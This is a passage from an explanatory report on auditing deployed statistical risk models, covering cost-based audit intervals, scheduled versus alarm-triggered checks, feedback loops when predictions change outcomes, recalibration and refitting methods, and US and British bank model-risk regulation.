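A growth rate doesn't help predict a sudden change, such as the 20% fall in the CAN score's O/E ratio after three stable years. For these failures, an auditor can weigh the cost of audits against the harm of finding out late. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes a well-known model of this tradeoff, which Barlow and colleagues developed for systems whose failures only an inspection can reveal.

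Suppose an audit costs K, sudden failures occur λ times a year, and an undetected failure does harm worth h a year. With audits every T years, the yearly cost of auditing is K/T. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* shows that an undetected failure lasts T/2 on average if it is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks. The total yearly cost is therefore about

C(T) = K/T + λhT/2

Setting the derivative, −K/T² + λh/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

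T = √(2K / (λh))

If an audit costs $20,000, a failure occurs every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and an undetected failure does $1,000,000 of harm a year, the best interval between audits is 0.28 years, or about 3.4 months. At that interval, audits cost about $71,000 a year and undetected failures cost about the same, for a total of about $141,000. The total would be $270,000 with annual audits and $261,000 with monthly ones.

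Nobody knows λ or h precisely, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in estimating them. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the chosen interval is twice as long as it should be, and the total cost is 25% above the minimum. For an auditor who can't estimate the failure rate at all, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* derives a schedule that minimises the worst-case expected cost.

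Kaio and Osaki also allow the failure rate, λ(t), to change over time. The best number of audits a year is approximately √(λ(t)h / 2K), so if failures are four times as likely in the months after a software upgrade, audits should be twice as frequent in those months. In a test with a rising failure rate, the schedule based on this approximation cost less than 0.5% more than the optimal schedule.

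The estimate of K should include the time that the people being audited spend on the audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that a formal internal audit often takes several weeks, and that more frequent audits mean more interviews, document requests and repairs to track. It recommends half-yearly or quarterly audits only for the parts of a system that change fastest.

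### The cheapest interval for gradual decline

When a model declines gradually, harm starts near zero and builds up. Suppose every audit ends with a repair that removes the error, and let K include the cost of the repair. If the harm per year rises in proportion to the time since the last repair, and reaches a rate of a after one year, the harm over an interval is aT²/2. The yearly cost is K/T + aT/2, and the cheapest interval is

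T = √(2K / a)

With K at $20,000 and a at $100,000, this is 7.6 months.

Harm often grows faster than the error, though. A slightly miscalibrated model changes the decision only for people near the threshold, for whom the right decision was a close call anyway. As the error doubles, roughly twice as many people get the wrong decision, and each wrong decision is on average about twice as harmful. If harm therefore rises with the square of the time since the last repair, the yearly cost is K/T + aT²/3 and the best interval is

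T = (3K / 2a)^(1/3)

The same figures give an interval of 8.0 months. The intervals from the two versions diverge as audits get more expensive, because the interval here grows with the cube root of the cost instead of the square root.

### Where the formulas fail

Both kinds of formula assume that an audit always finds the error. If it misses a failure with probability b, the failure lasts T(1 + b) / (2(1 − b)) on average, and the best interval for sudden failures becomes

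T = √(2K(1 − b) / (λh(1 + b)))

This agrees with Kaio and Osaki's result for imperfect inspections. An audit with 80% power has b = 0.2, which shortens the interval in the example from 3.4 months to 2.8. But a shorter interval yields fewer outcomes, which reduces the audit's power. In 3.4 months the small hospital would have about 11 outcomes and a 9% chance of detecting a 20% error. On that schedule, it would be likely to detect only much larger failures.

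Label delay adds d to the duration of every failure, no matter how often the auditor checks. In the example, a one-year delay would add λhd, or $500,000, to the annual cost, more than three times the total cost of the optimal schedule. Money would then be far better spent on getting outcomes sooner, or on a good early signal, than on extra audits.

A constant failure rate is also doubtful, because many faults are present on the first day. An auditor should therefore check the system soon after launch, even if the formula allows a long wait.

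The harm may fall on someone who doesn't pay for the audit, as it does with court risk scores. For those scores, h has to include defendants' losses, or the interval between audits will be too long.

Finally, the formulas assume that failures don't depend on the audit dates, but an operator that knows the dates can prepare for them. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) sets up several schedules against such an operator, including audits every third round, audits in randomly chosen rounds, and audits every round once one has found a suspicious gap. It also flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases, because an operator might otherwise hide a problem by supplying too little data to reveal it.

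Unpredictable audits take longer, on average, to catch a failure. If audits come completely at random at an average rate of one a quarter, the average failure goes unnoticed for three months, compared with one and a half on a fixed quarterly schedule. Choosing one random date within each quarter raises the average only to 1.75 months. The operator still can't tell which week the auditor will come, although after an early visit it knows there won't be another until the next quarter.

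### Calendar or alarm

An operator could also wait for an alarm before auditing. The closest experiments concern retraining, where the choice is similar. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a fixed schedule with two triggers. One retrained the model when its recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other used the adaptive-window detector ADWIN. Each policy could retrain a frozen model at most 5, 10 or 20 times over a simulated stream of 10,000 cases. Halfway through the stream, the relationship between inputs and outcomes began to change. The table gives the average accuracy after the change began.

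| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly outperformed the triggers except when the relationship kept switching back and forth, where the triggers did better but not by a statistically significant margin. The error threshold reacted to noise and used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before anything had changed. It did much better after a sudden change when retraining was slow, because a retraining in progress blocked further false alarms. Under gradual change, the error rose too smoothly to trigger ADWIN, which used only 30% of its allowed retrainings.

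The design favoured the schedule because the change always began at the midpoint, when an evenly spaced schedule was sure to have about half its retrainings left. A false alarm also did unusual harm, since it used up one of a few retrainings, whereas an auditor can answer an alarm with a quick check. On the other hand, every outcome arrived immediately, and Dasari expects triggers to do worse when labels are delayed.

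In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) found less support for schedules. On six of seven datasets, ADWIN at its stricter setting had a lower combined cost of errors and retraining than a periodic rule. The periodic rule had to learn its frequency from a short run of earlier data, which may partly explain why it did worse. The two studies together don't establish that either approach is generally better.

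Regol and colleagues mainly criticize drift detectors for ignoring the cost of retraining. On electricity price data, ADWIN retrained about once per trial whether retraining was cheap or expensive. The best policy with perfect foresight retrained between five and six times when it was cheap and never when it was expensive. Their method forecasts the future accuracy of the current model and of a retrained one, then retrains only if the expected gain outweighs the cost. It beat all the detectors and the periodic rule on all seven datasets, though on two by less than 1%. An auditor could likewise bring the next audit forward when the forecast error passes the limit, even if the measured error has not.

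Clinical evidence suggests that the first few checks bring most of the benefit. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) tested a model that predicts death within a year, using data on US lung transplants from 2010 to 2015, with about 60 deaths a quarter. Without updates, the model's Brier score was 0.118 (lower is better). Recalibrating the overall level of risk every two years improved the score to 0.114, and doing so every quarter improved it only to 0.113. Even these gains are optimistic, because the study applied each update to the next group of patients, while a hospital would have had to wait a year for the outcomes.

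*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that checked a model on a schedule and updated it only when its error exceeded a limit. The model predicted whether Covid-19 patients at 12 New York hospitals would survive for 28 days. After every 500 new patients, the system examined the latest 2,000 and recalibrated the model if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points. Over 25,677 patients, the gap was 11.9 points without updates and 1.6 with them. About 11% of these patients died, so each check covered roughly 220 deaths, close to the 236 in the calculation above. Scheduling checks by number of patients instead of months also made them more frequent during waves of infection, when treatment and the virus were changing fastest. The team chose the 2,000-patient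 window and the 3-point limit by searching for settings that worked well, so another hospital shouldn't expect quite as large an improvement.

Some triggers don't require statistics. Vanderbilt knew it was extending its suicide model to a much broader group of patients, and could have ordered an audit before the first new prediction. A new version of the software, a change in diagnosis codes or a new lending policy can also trigger an audit. For models that an outside company hosts, *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recommends a new audit whenever the provider announces that it will retire or redirect a model, or when the model's technical fingerprint changes. Deciding how large a change must be to trigger an audit is harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit's assurance should lapse after a material change, but finds no consensus on what counts as one for the most advanced systems.

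Triggers also depend on somebody watching for them. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Without such a plan, a lack of alarms may mean only that nobody has looked. The safest arrangement is to set a latest date for the next audit. Alarms and known changes can bring the audit forward but never delay it past that date. An early audit should reset that date only if it covered everything the scheduled audit would have. An audit of one broken data feed, for example, would leave the date unchanged.

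## Finding out why performance fell, and repairing the model

A bad audit result shows that predictions no longer match outcomes, but not why. An observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 0.5 can mean that patients have become healthier, that a data feed is broken, or that doctors acted on the model's warnings and prevented half of the events it predicted. Recalibration is the right repair if patients have become healthier, but it would only hide a broken feed. If doctors were preventing the events, recalibration would lower the predicted risks and could lead them to stop the care that was working.

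### Where to look first

The sensible order is to check for a data fault, then a change in how staff use the model, then a change in the population, then a change in medical or business practice, and finally an effect of the model itself. The early checks are quick and may show that the model needs no repair. The model's own effect is the hardest cause to establish, but the auditor has to consider it before anyone retrains the model.

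Davis and colleagues note that correcting a technical error, such as one introduced by a new data standard, can be enough to restore performance. Suppose blood test results stop reaching the model and the software fills in normal values, causing the model to underestimate risk. If an analyst raises every prediction to compensate, the model will overestimate risk once the real results return.

Records can also change in meaning. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects published explanations of miscalibration, including one for a prostate cancer model built on data from a screening trial. Trial staff asked every man about his family history, but in ordinary records doctors tend to note only striking cases, such as a close relative who had aggressive cancer when young. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in ordinary records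 than it did in the trial, so the model underestimated risk.

A change in how a model is used can look like decay. CHARGE-AF, a model that predicts atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), was developed on a community sample and underestimated risk when researchers tested it on stroke patients at an academic hospital. To tell the two apart, an auditor can recalculate the results for only the original type of patient, as Davis and colleagues did for Vanderbilt's suicide model.

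If the model is still used in the same way, the people it is used on may have changed. An analyst can weight recent cases so that their ages and other traits match the development data. If the model performs as well on the weighted cases as it did originally, the new mix of people explains the fall. Adjusting the model's overall level of risk may not repair it, though. Two dementia models still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after this adjustment, because they were developed on younger people and the links between dementia and predictors such as cholesterol vary with age.

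Changes in practice alter outcomes for people whose records look the same as before, as happened when mortgage lenders stopped making extra checks. The prostate cancer model was built when doctors took six tissue samples per biopsy. They later took twelve, and pathologists began to grade more tumours as high-risk.

These explanations are plausible but hard to prove. Swaminathan and colleagues' table lists the prostate model twice, once with biopsies and grading as the cause and once with family history. It also lists a model of heart and metabolic disease twice, with wider use of preventive drugs as one cause and a different definition of disease as the other. The table doesn't show how much each cause contributed. An auditor should look for evidence that fits only one explanation, such as a jump in the O/E ratio in the month when a clinic changed how it did biopsies.

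### When a model prevents what it predicts

Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk, and the hospital gives them extra care that halves that risk. Fifteen of them have the event instead of 30. The O/E ratio for this group is 0.5, so a useful model looks badly calibrated. The AUROC also falls, because the flagged patients' outcomes are now closer to everyone else's. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) points out that the better a model and the treatment it prompts work, the faster the model appears to degrade.

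Retraining can then harm patients. A model fitted to the new outcomes predicts a 15% risk for the same patients, which is their risk with the extra care. If the hospital offers that care only above 20%, these patients lose it and 30 of them have the event. The next retraining raises their predicted risk back to 30%, so they get the extra care again and the cycle repeats.

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed such cycles when each version replaces the last and analysts fit it only to the latest data. They proved that the predictions can settle or end up alternating between two values, depending on how strongly care responds to the score. This table shows an example of each for 100 patients whose risk without extra care is always 30%. In the last two columns, the amount of care is proportional to the predicted risk,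 and a prediction of 30% still brings enough care to halve the risk.

| Version of the model | Prediction, care only above 20% | Events | Prediction, care in proportion to risk | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 15 | 30% | 15 |
| First retraining | 15% | 30 | 15% | 22.5 |
| Second retraining | 30% | 15 | 22.5% | 18.8 |
| Third retraining | 15% | 30 | 18.8% | 20.6 |
| Much later | 15% or 30% | 30 or 15 | 20% | 20 |

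With proportional care, the model ends up perfectly calibrated, predicting 20% for a group in which 20 patients have the event. Only 15 patients had the event under the original model, even though it looked badly calibrated. The hospital ends up providing less care, which matters if care is scarce, but Liley and colleagues show that the end point isn't generally the best use of limited care either.

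The best-known estimates of the damage retraining can do come from a simulation by Vaid and colleagues, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The simulation varied how often clinicians followed a model's advice and how well the treatment worked. After a single retraining, a mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity when sensitivity was held at 90%, so it raised more false alarms while predicting the same share of deaths.

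One model can also distort the data for another. A mortality model built after a kidney-injury model was in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because treatment prompted by the first model had changed who died. When the two ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These ranges depend on assumptions about treatment and compliance, which hospitals rarely know in advance, so they show that the loss can be large but not how large it would be at a particular hospital. An auditor should therefore ask which other models were used on the same patients.

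### When a prediction makes itself true

Feedback can also make a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model of six-month survival to treat only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefited most.

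An invented example shows what an auditor would see. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones, and when everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survived for six months. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast group drops to 25%. The AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because 15 more people in every 100 with fast tumours have died, which widens the gap between the groups.

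A calibration check would at first catch a model that predicted 40% survival when only 25% of patients survived, but recalibration would then remove the warning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. A model gives a transplant patient with lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers the machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Patients below the cutoff die without the machine, and the model retrained on their deaths puts their chance at 0%. If the machine later improves, the records won't show that it could now save such patients.

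A rise or fall in AUROC means little unless the auditor knows how people were treated before the model was deployed. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' analysis, if nobody was treated before and high-risk patients now are, a fall in AUROC means that the model helped and a rise means that it did harm. If everybody was treated before and only high-risk patients now are, the meanings are reversed. These rules assume a single yes-or-no predictor and no other changes, so they can guide interpretation but can't replace a trial.

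The same analysis shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it changed nothing, so it was useless for treatment decisions. In a real hospital, the O/E ratio could also stay at 1 because a rise in underlying risk offset the benefit of treatment. Even so, if a hospital bought the model to prevent events and the O/E ratio hasn't changed, the auditor should ask whether anyone acts on the model's predictions.

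### What repeated retraining leads to

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers both kinds of feedback in one framework. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that result from using that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its error on a case Z. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

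PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ)

Retraining does something different. It finds the parameters with the lowest error on the data produced by the previous version:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

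ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change, γ how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the error can change. For the squared error of a single prediction, γ and β are equal, so the guarantee requires ε to be below 1. With proportional care in the table above, raising the prediction by one point lowers the event rate by half a point, so ε is 0.5 and the predictions settle. With a 20% cut-off, a tiny change in the prediction can halve the event rate, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

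Perdomo and colleagues see retraining as a natural way to reach an equilibrium. This makes sense for a traffic forecast that only has to be accurate once drivers have reacted to it. It is less attractive for a hospital, where the equilibrium may mean more deaths. Retraining may not even help accuracy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which it converges to the model with the highest possible performative risk, meaning the expected loss on the data that results from deploying the model.

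Minimising performative risk directly has a different problem, because it can favour predictions that make outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict. A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates this. If nobody acted on a prediction, two groups would have outcome rates of 70% and 30%. For every percentage point by which a prediction departs from 50%, the true rate moves a further 0.2 points in the same direction. Retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which match the resulting true rates. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 83% and 17%, and the true rates become 77% and 23%. A bank that minimised error this way would push its riskier borrowers further towards default.

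Later work has not removed the gap between accuracy and benefit. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape outcomes and still pass computational tests meant to distinguish their predictions from the truth. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes versions of retraining that limit how much each new model differs from the last or protect under-represented groups. These methods can make retraining steadier or fairer, but a hospital still needs to know what would happen to patients without the model.

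### Measuring the risk without the model

The most direct remedy is an untreated comparison group. Liley and colleagues suggest leaving a random set of people without a score in each period and using their outcomes to estimate the risk when no score guides care. The ethical problem is that these people lose any benefit of the model. If the hospital in the first example withheld the scores of 100 high-risk patients, about 30 would have the event, and the estimated range for their risk would be roughly 21% to 39%. That range is narrow enough to rule out 15%, but about 15 people would have an event that the extra care could have prevented.

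A hospital can learn more by scoring every patient but showing alerts for only a random half. If high-scoring patients have a 30% event rate without alerts and 15% with them, the model is still accurate and the alerts work. If the rate is 15% in both groups, the underlying risk has fallen and the alerts have no effect. Doctors can still use their own judgement to treat patients in either group, which reduces the harm from withholding alerts.

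Such a trial is easiest to defend before launch, while nobody knows whether the alerts help. Once there is good evidence that they save lives, hiding them to keep the training data clean is very hard to justify. Balcarcel and colleagues favour randomising whole units or hospitals, but warn that a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

The alternative to withholding care is to model the treatment. Lenert and colleagues recommend modelling the outcome and the interventions together. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, agree with the aim but reply that adding treatments as extra variables isn't enough. They want the model to estimate each person's risk without treatment, which requires causal inference methods.

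In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) entered the details of a 75-year-old smoker who takes blood-pressure drugs into PREDICT, a New Zealand heart-risk model, and got a five-year risk of 15%. When they changed only the answer about the drugs to "no", the risk fell to 11%. The drugs don't cause heart disease, but doctors prescribe them to people who already have high blood pressure, and the model has no variable for an earlier diagnosis. Fitting a model only to untreated people doesn't solve this, because they tend to be healthier in ways the records don't show.

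Leaving treatment out of the model is also risky. One pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. If doctors had used the score to send low-risk patients home, those with asthma would have lost the care that kept their risk low. Accounting for treatment properly requires records of who received it and why, and assumes that the records include every important reason for treatment. This approach harms nobody during data collection, but if the assumption is wrong, bad advice harms patients later.

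All of these methods work better if the operator records who saw each prediction and what they did next. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record model use to keep their models viable, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid's advice to start tracking affected patients promptly. An auditor can use these records to compare O/E ratios on either side of the alert threshold. A ratio of 0.5 just above the threshold and 1.0 just below it suggests that the alerts lowered the ratio, while 0.5 on both sides suggests that risk fell generally.

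### Repairs, from least to most invasive

Once the cause is known, the operator should make the smallest change that fixes the problem. The mildest repair adjusts the intercept, which moves every prediction up or down on the log-odds scale. At the end of the British study, EuroSCORE's average prediction was 7.6% and the death rate was 2.8%. The shift is approximately

log(0.028 / 0.972) − log(0.076 / 0.924) = −3.55 − (−2.50) = −1.05

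A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. After the shift this becomes −2.44, or a risk of about 8%. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

This shortcut treats all patients as if they had the average risk. For the invented clinic at the start of the report, it gives a shift of −0.72, while the exact shift was −0.74. The gap grows when patients' risks differ widely, so an analyst should fit the shift to individual records.

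The next repair also adjusts the slope. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, set out the formula in their plan for updating T-MACS, a decision aid for patients with chest pain:

new linear predictor = a + b × old linear predictor

The analyst estimates a and b from recent outcomes. For Kopanitsa's System A, whose calibration slope fell to 0.71, b would be 0.71. If its predictions of 10% were still accurate, a would be −0.64. The order of the predictions doesn't change as long as b is positive.

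If the ranking itself has deteriorated, the operator has to refit the model by estimating every weight again, perhaps with new predictors. This takes more data: for a version of T-MACS with extra variables, Reynard and colleagues wanted data on at least 170 heart attacks, which meant about 2,460 patients. Replacing the model with a new design discards what the old one had learned from earlier patients. *Prognosis and prognostic research*, a series in the medical journal BMJ, advises trying to modify an existing model before developing another.

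Larger repairs may add little to adjusting the intercept, as they did in Levy and colleagues' New York Covid-19 models. Adjusting only the intercept cut their main model's calibration gap from 11.9 percentage points to 2.1. Adjusting the slope as well brought it to 1.6, and refitting brought it to 1.4, so adjusting the intercept alone achieved about 93% of the improvement from refitting. For a model made of many decision trees, refitting reduced the gap no more than adjusting the intercept did, and it gave a lower AUROC (0.749 compared with 0.759). Each refit used only 2,000 patients, which is few for such a flexible model.

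Refitting can be worthwhile when more than the level of risk has changed. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency visits. A frozen model had an average AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 for one retrained every six months. Retraining every quarter brought no further benefit, with an average of 0.892.

### Testing for the smallest sufficient update

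An analyst can choose between these repairs using a procedure that Vergouwe and colleagues published in 2017. It compares each simpler option with a full refit, starting with no change. Each comparison measures how much better the refit explains recent outcomes and tests whether chance could account for the difference. The procedure stops at the first option that the refit doesn't significantly improve on. The following example, for a model with seven predictors, is invented.

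| Option compared with a full refit | Extra parameters in the refit | Improvement from the refit | Improvement needed at the 5% level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 41.0 | 15.5 | Reject |
| New intercept | 7 | 13.0 | 14.1 | Accept and stop |
| New intercept and slope | 6 | Not tested | 12.6 | |

The improvement is twice the difference in log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit. A refit always fits the recent data at least as well as the simpler options, so the more extra parameters it has, the larger the improvement must be to pass the test. A model that needs no change has only about a 5% chance of being altered.

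The test's result depends on sample size, as an audit's does. It will often lead to no change for a small hospital and nearly always to a refit for a lender with a million loans. Davis and colleagues criticise such tests for measuring statistical rather than clinical importance, and for not checking whether the chosen update makes the model good enough to use. The operator should therefore test the repaired model on later cases against the limit its users can tolerate.

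None of these tests can detect feedback. In the example of the 100 patients, their results would support lowering the predictions from 30% to 15%, and more data would only strengthen that support.

### The case against automatic recalibration

Swaminathan and colleagues use the term reflexive recalibration for any mathematical adjustment made without asking why the model was wrong. Suppose Hospital A builds a model that predicts cancer recurrence. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated because the two hospitals' pathologists examine tumours differently, but adjusts it without looking for the cause. If Hospital A's methods are the usual ones, most other hospitals should use the original model. If Hospital B is about to adopt those methods, the original will soon work better than the adjusted model at Hospital B too.

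They also criticise the earlier recalibration of the Framingham heart-disease model for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women without any discussion of why the model had overestimated these groups' risk. Giving an ethnic group its own intercept is equivalent to adding race as a predictor, which they think needs a strong causal reason.

Investigations take time, and patients continue to receive wrong predictions while they run. The automatic system in the New York hospitals corrected large errors during a pandemic, when investigators could hardly have separated the causes in time. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that a full explanation often can't be found, and say they don't oppose recalibration. They argue that even a partial explanation helps and can spare other hospitals the same work. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer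 than five beds, so a separate study at each is unrealistic.

How strong their argument is depends on how the score is used. If it only informs patients or compares hospitals, automatic adjustment carries little risk of feedback, so it is reasonable to correct the model quickly and investigate afterwards. If the score decides who gets treatment, somebody should first check whether the treatment prevented the missing events. Reynard and colleagues' patient representatives asked for human oversight of automatic updates, so the team planned quarterly updates with review meetings for the first year before moving to updates after every patient.

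### Withdrawing a model

Withdrawing a model is the right choice when no available repair would lead to better decisions than staff would make alone, or when its errors are dangerous and nobody can explain them. Davis and colleagues report that vendors' licences may forbid hospitals to recalibrate or retrain their products, and that hospitals have had to switch off commercial tools after finding drift. They found no settled guidance on whether to pause a model that deteriorates for only one demographic group.

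Switching off a model has its own risks. If the model in the first example was preventing events, withdrawing it would raise the number of events among those 100 patients from 15 back to 30. The operator should tell staff what has changed and what to use instead, and can keep calculating the scores without showing them to staff. If the event rate among high-scoring patients then rises to match the old predictions, the model was probably accurate all along, and the operator should restore it without recalibration.

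## What regulators require after deployment

Few regulators set a deadline for rechecking a risk model. From 2011 until April 2026, US bank regulators asked for a yearly review of every model. New York City still requires a yearly audit of some hiring tools, but the audit doesn't measure accuracy. Most other rules let the organisation choose an interval to suit the risk.

### The yearly review at US banks

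In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models, which bankers usually call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. Under the guidance (OCC, 2011), banks were to review each model at least once a year to decide whether it was working as intended and whether the existing checks were enough. This review could simply confirm earlier work. Banks were also to carry out a full validation "at some fixed interval", but the regulators let each bank choose how long that interval should be.

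A full validation had three parts: an assessment of the model's design, continuing monitoring, and a comparison of predictions with real outcomes from a period not used to build the model. For models whose outcomes take years to arrive, banks were to add early-warning measures shortly after launch.

Banks were also expected to track overrides, the cases in which staff reject a model's output. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, were a sign that the model needed revision. Tracking overrides is an easy way to compare a model with expert judgement, though a lender can check only the overrides that led to a loan.

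The people validating a model were to have no responsibility for building or using it, and no stake in the result. If outcomes stayed outside limits the bank had set in advance, the bank was to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model, have someone independent review the change, and then test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. Each bank's list of models was to include how long each one was expected to remain valid.

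The OCC stressed that validation matters in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. It gave the example of a credit model that misses a change in lending standards, leading the bank to make costly decisions before the deterioration is visible. Rajan and colleagues had described the same failure in subprime mortgages two years earlier.

### How the yearly review ended

*Model Risk Management* (2025), a bulletin the OCC issued for community banks in October 2025, explained that some banks had read "fixed interval" in its guidance as "annual". Even small banks with simple models had run full validations every year or set up their own modelling teams. The OCC told banks with up to $30 billion in assets that its guidance did not require annual validation. It also said it would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models, if the bank had chosen the frequency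 reasonably. The bulletin gives no figures for how many banks had done more than the guidance required or what it cost them.

On 17 April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not call for a yearly review or set a fixed interval for validation. The timing now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and what data exist. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it need only list the model and monitor its performance and whether its importance grows.

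The regulators also softened their guidance on responding to a bad result. In 2011 they wrote that adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" when errors persistently fall outside the bank's limits, and in 2026 they changed this to "may be warranted". Reviewers still need enough independence to be objective, but the quality of a validation now depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the regulators also removed the detailed passages on early-warning measures, override analysis and parallel tests of old and new versions. Banks can still do all of this, but the early-warning measures were the most useful part of the old text for outcomes that take a long time to appear, such as mortgage defaults.

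SR 26-2 "does not set forth enforceable standards", and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Regulators can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models. An examiner who found a missed check would therefore still have to show that the bank's conduct was unsafe or illegal. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called on regulators to scrap other recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder to issue.

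The guidance now defines a "model" as complex and excludes simple arithmetic, so some formulas may fall outside it. A score that adds up favourable factors, like Burgess's for Illinois parolees, could arguably be excluded, although its probabilities go out of date like any other model's. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

The regulators left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on a user's behalf) because these are new and changing quickly. But PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", its new name for artificial intelligence. The framework suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure rather than on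 technical sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may need closer control than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that examiners may consider how quickly a system changes when they judge how often a bank checks it, but that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

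### British banks sort their models into tiers

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, chose a risk-based approach from the start, but with more structure. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. The principles apply to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

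Each firm assigns every model a tier based on its materiality and complexity. Materiality reflects how much money or how many customers depend on the model, and complexity reflects features such as its data and how easily people can interpret it. The tier determines how often the firm monitors the model and how often independent staff revalidate it. Owners, users or developers may do the monitoring, but the validators have to judge whether that monitoring is adequate.

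The board sets limits for acceptable performance. Firms need written criteria for when a breach calls for recalibration or redevelopment, and a procedure for finding the root cause. They may also restrict or prohibit a model's use. If staff keep correcting a model's output by hand for the same reason, the firm must consider whether the model's design is at fault. This requirement would help with the problem Swaminathan and colleagues describe, in which repeated adjustments hide an unexplained error.

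*Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* (Lagan) reports that the same principles began to apply to stress-testing models in April 2026, for banks that use their own capital models. The American stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shows why such models need rechecking, because nobody refitted its model for years. The regulator owned that model, however, so rules for banks would not have helped.

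Tiering leaves much to firms' discretion, and the regulator has found weaknesses in how they use it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with 21 firms, reports that firms generally tied monitoring frequency to a model's tier but set no numerical limits in their policies. In some cases, a firm's list of models contradicted its policy. For example, the policy might rate every machine-learning model as at least medium in complexity while the list rated some as low. A model placed in too low a tier is checked too rarely even if the firm follows its schedule.

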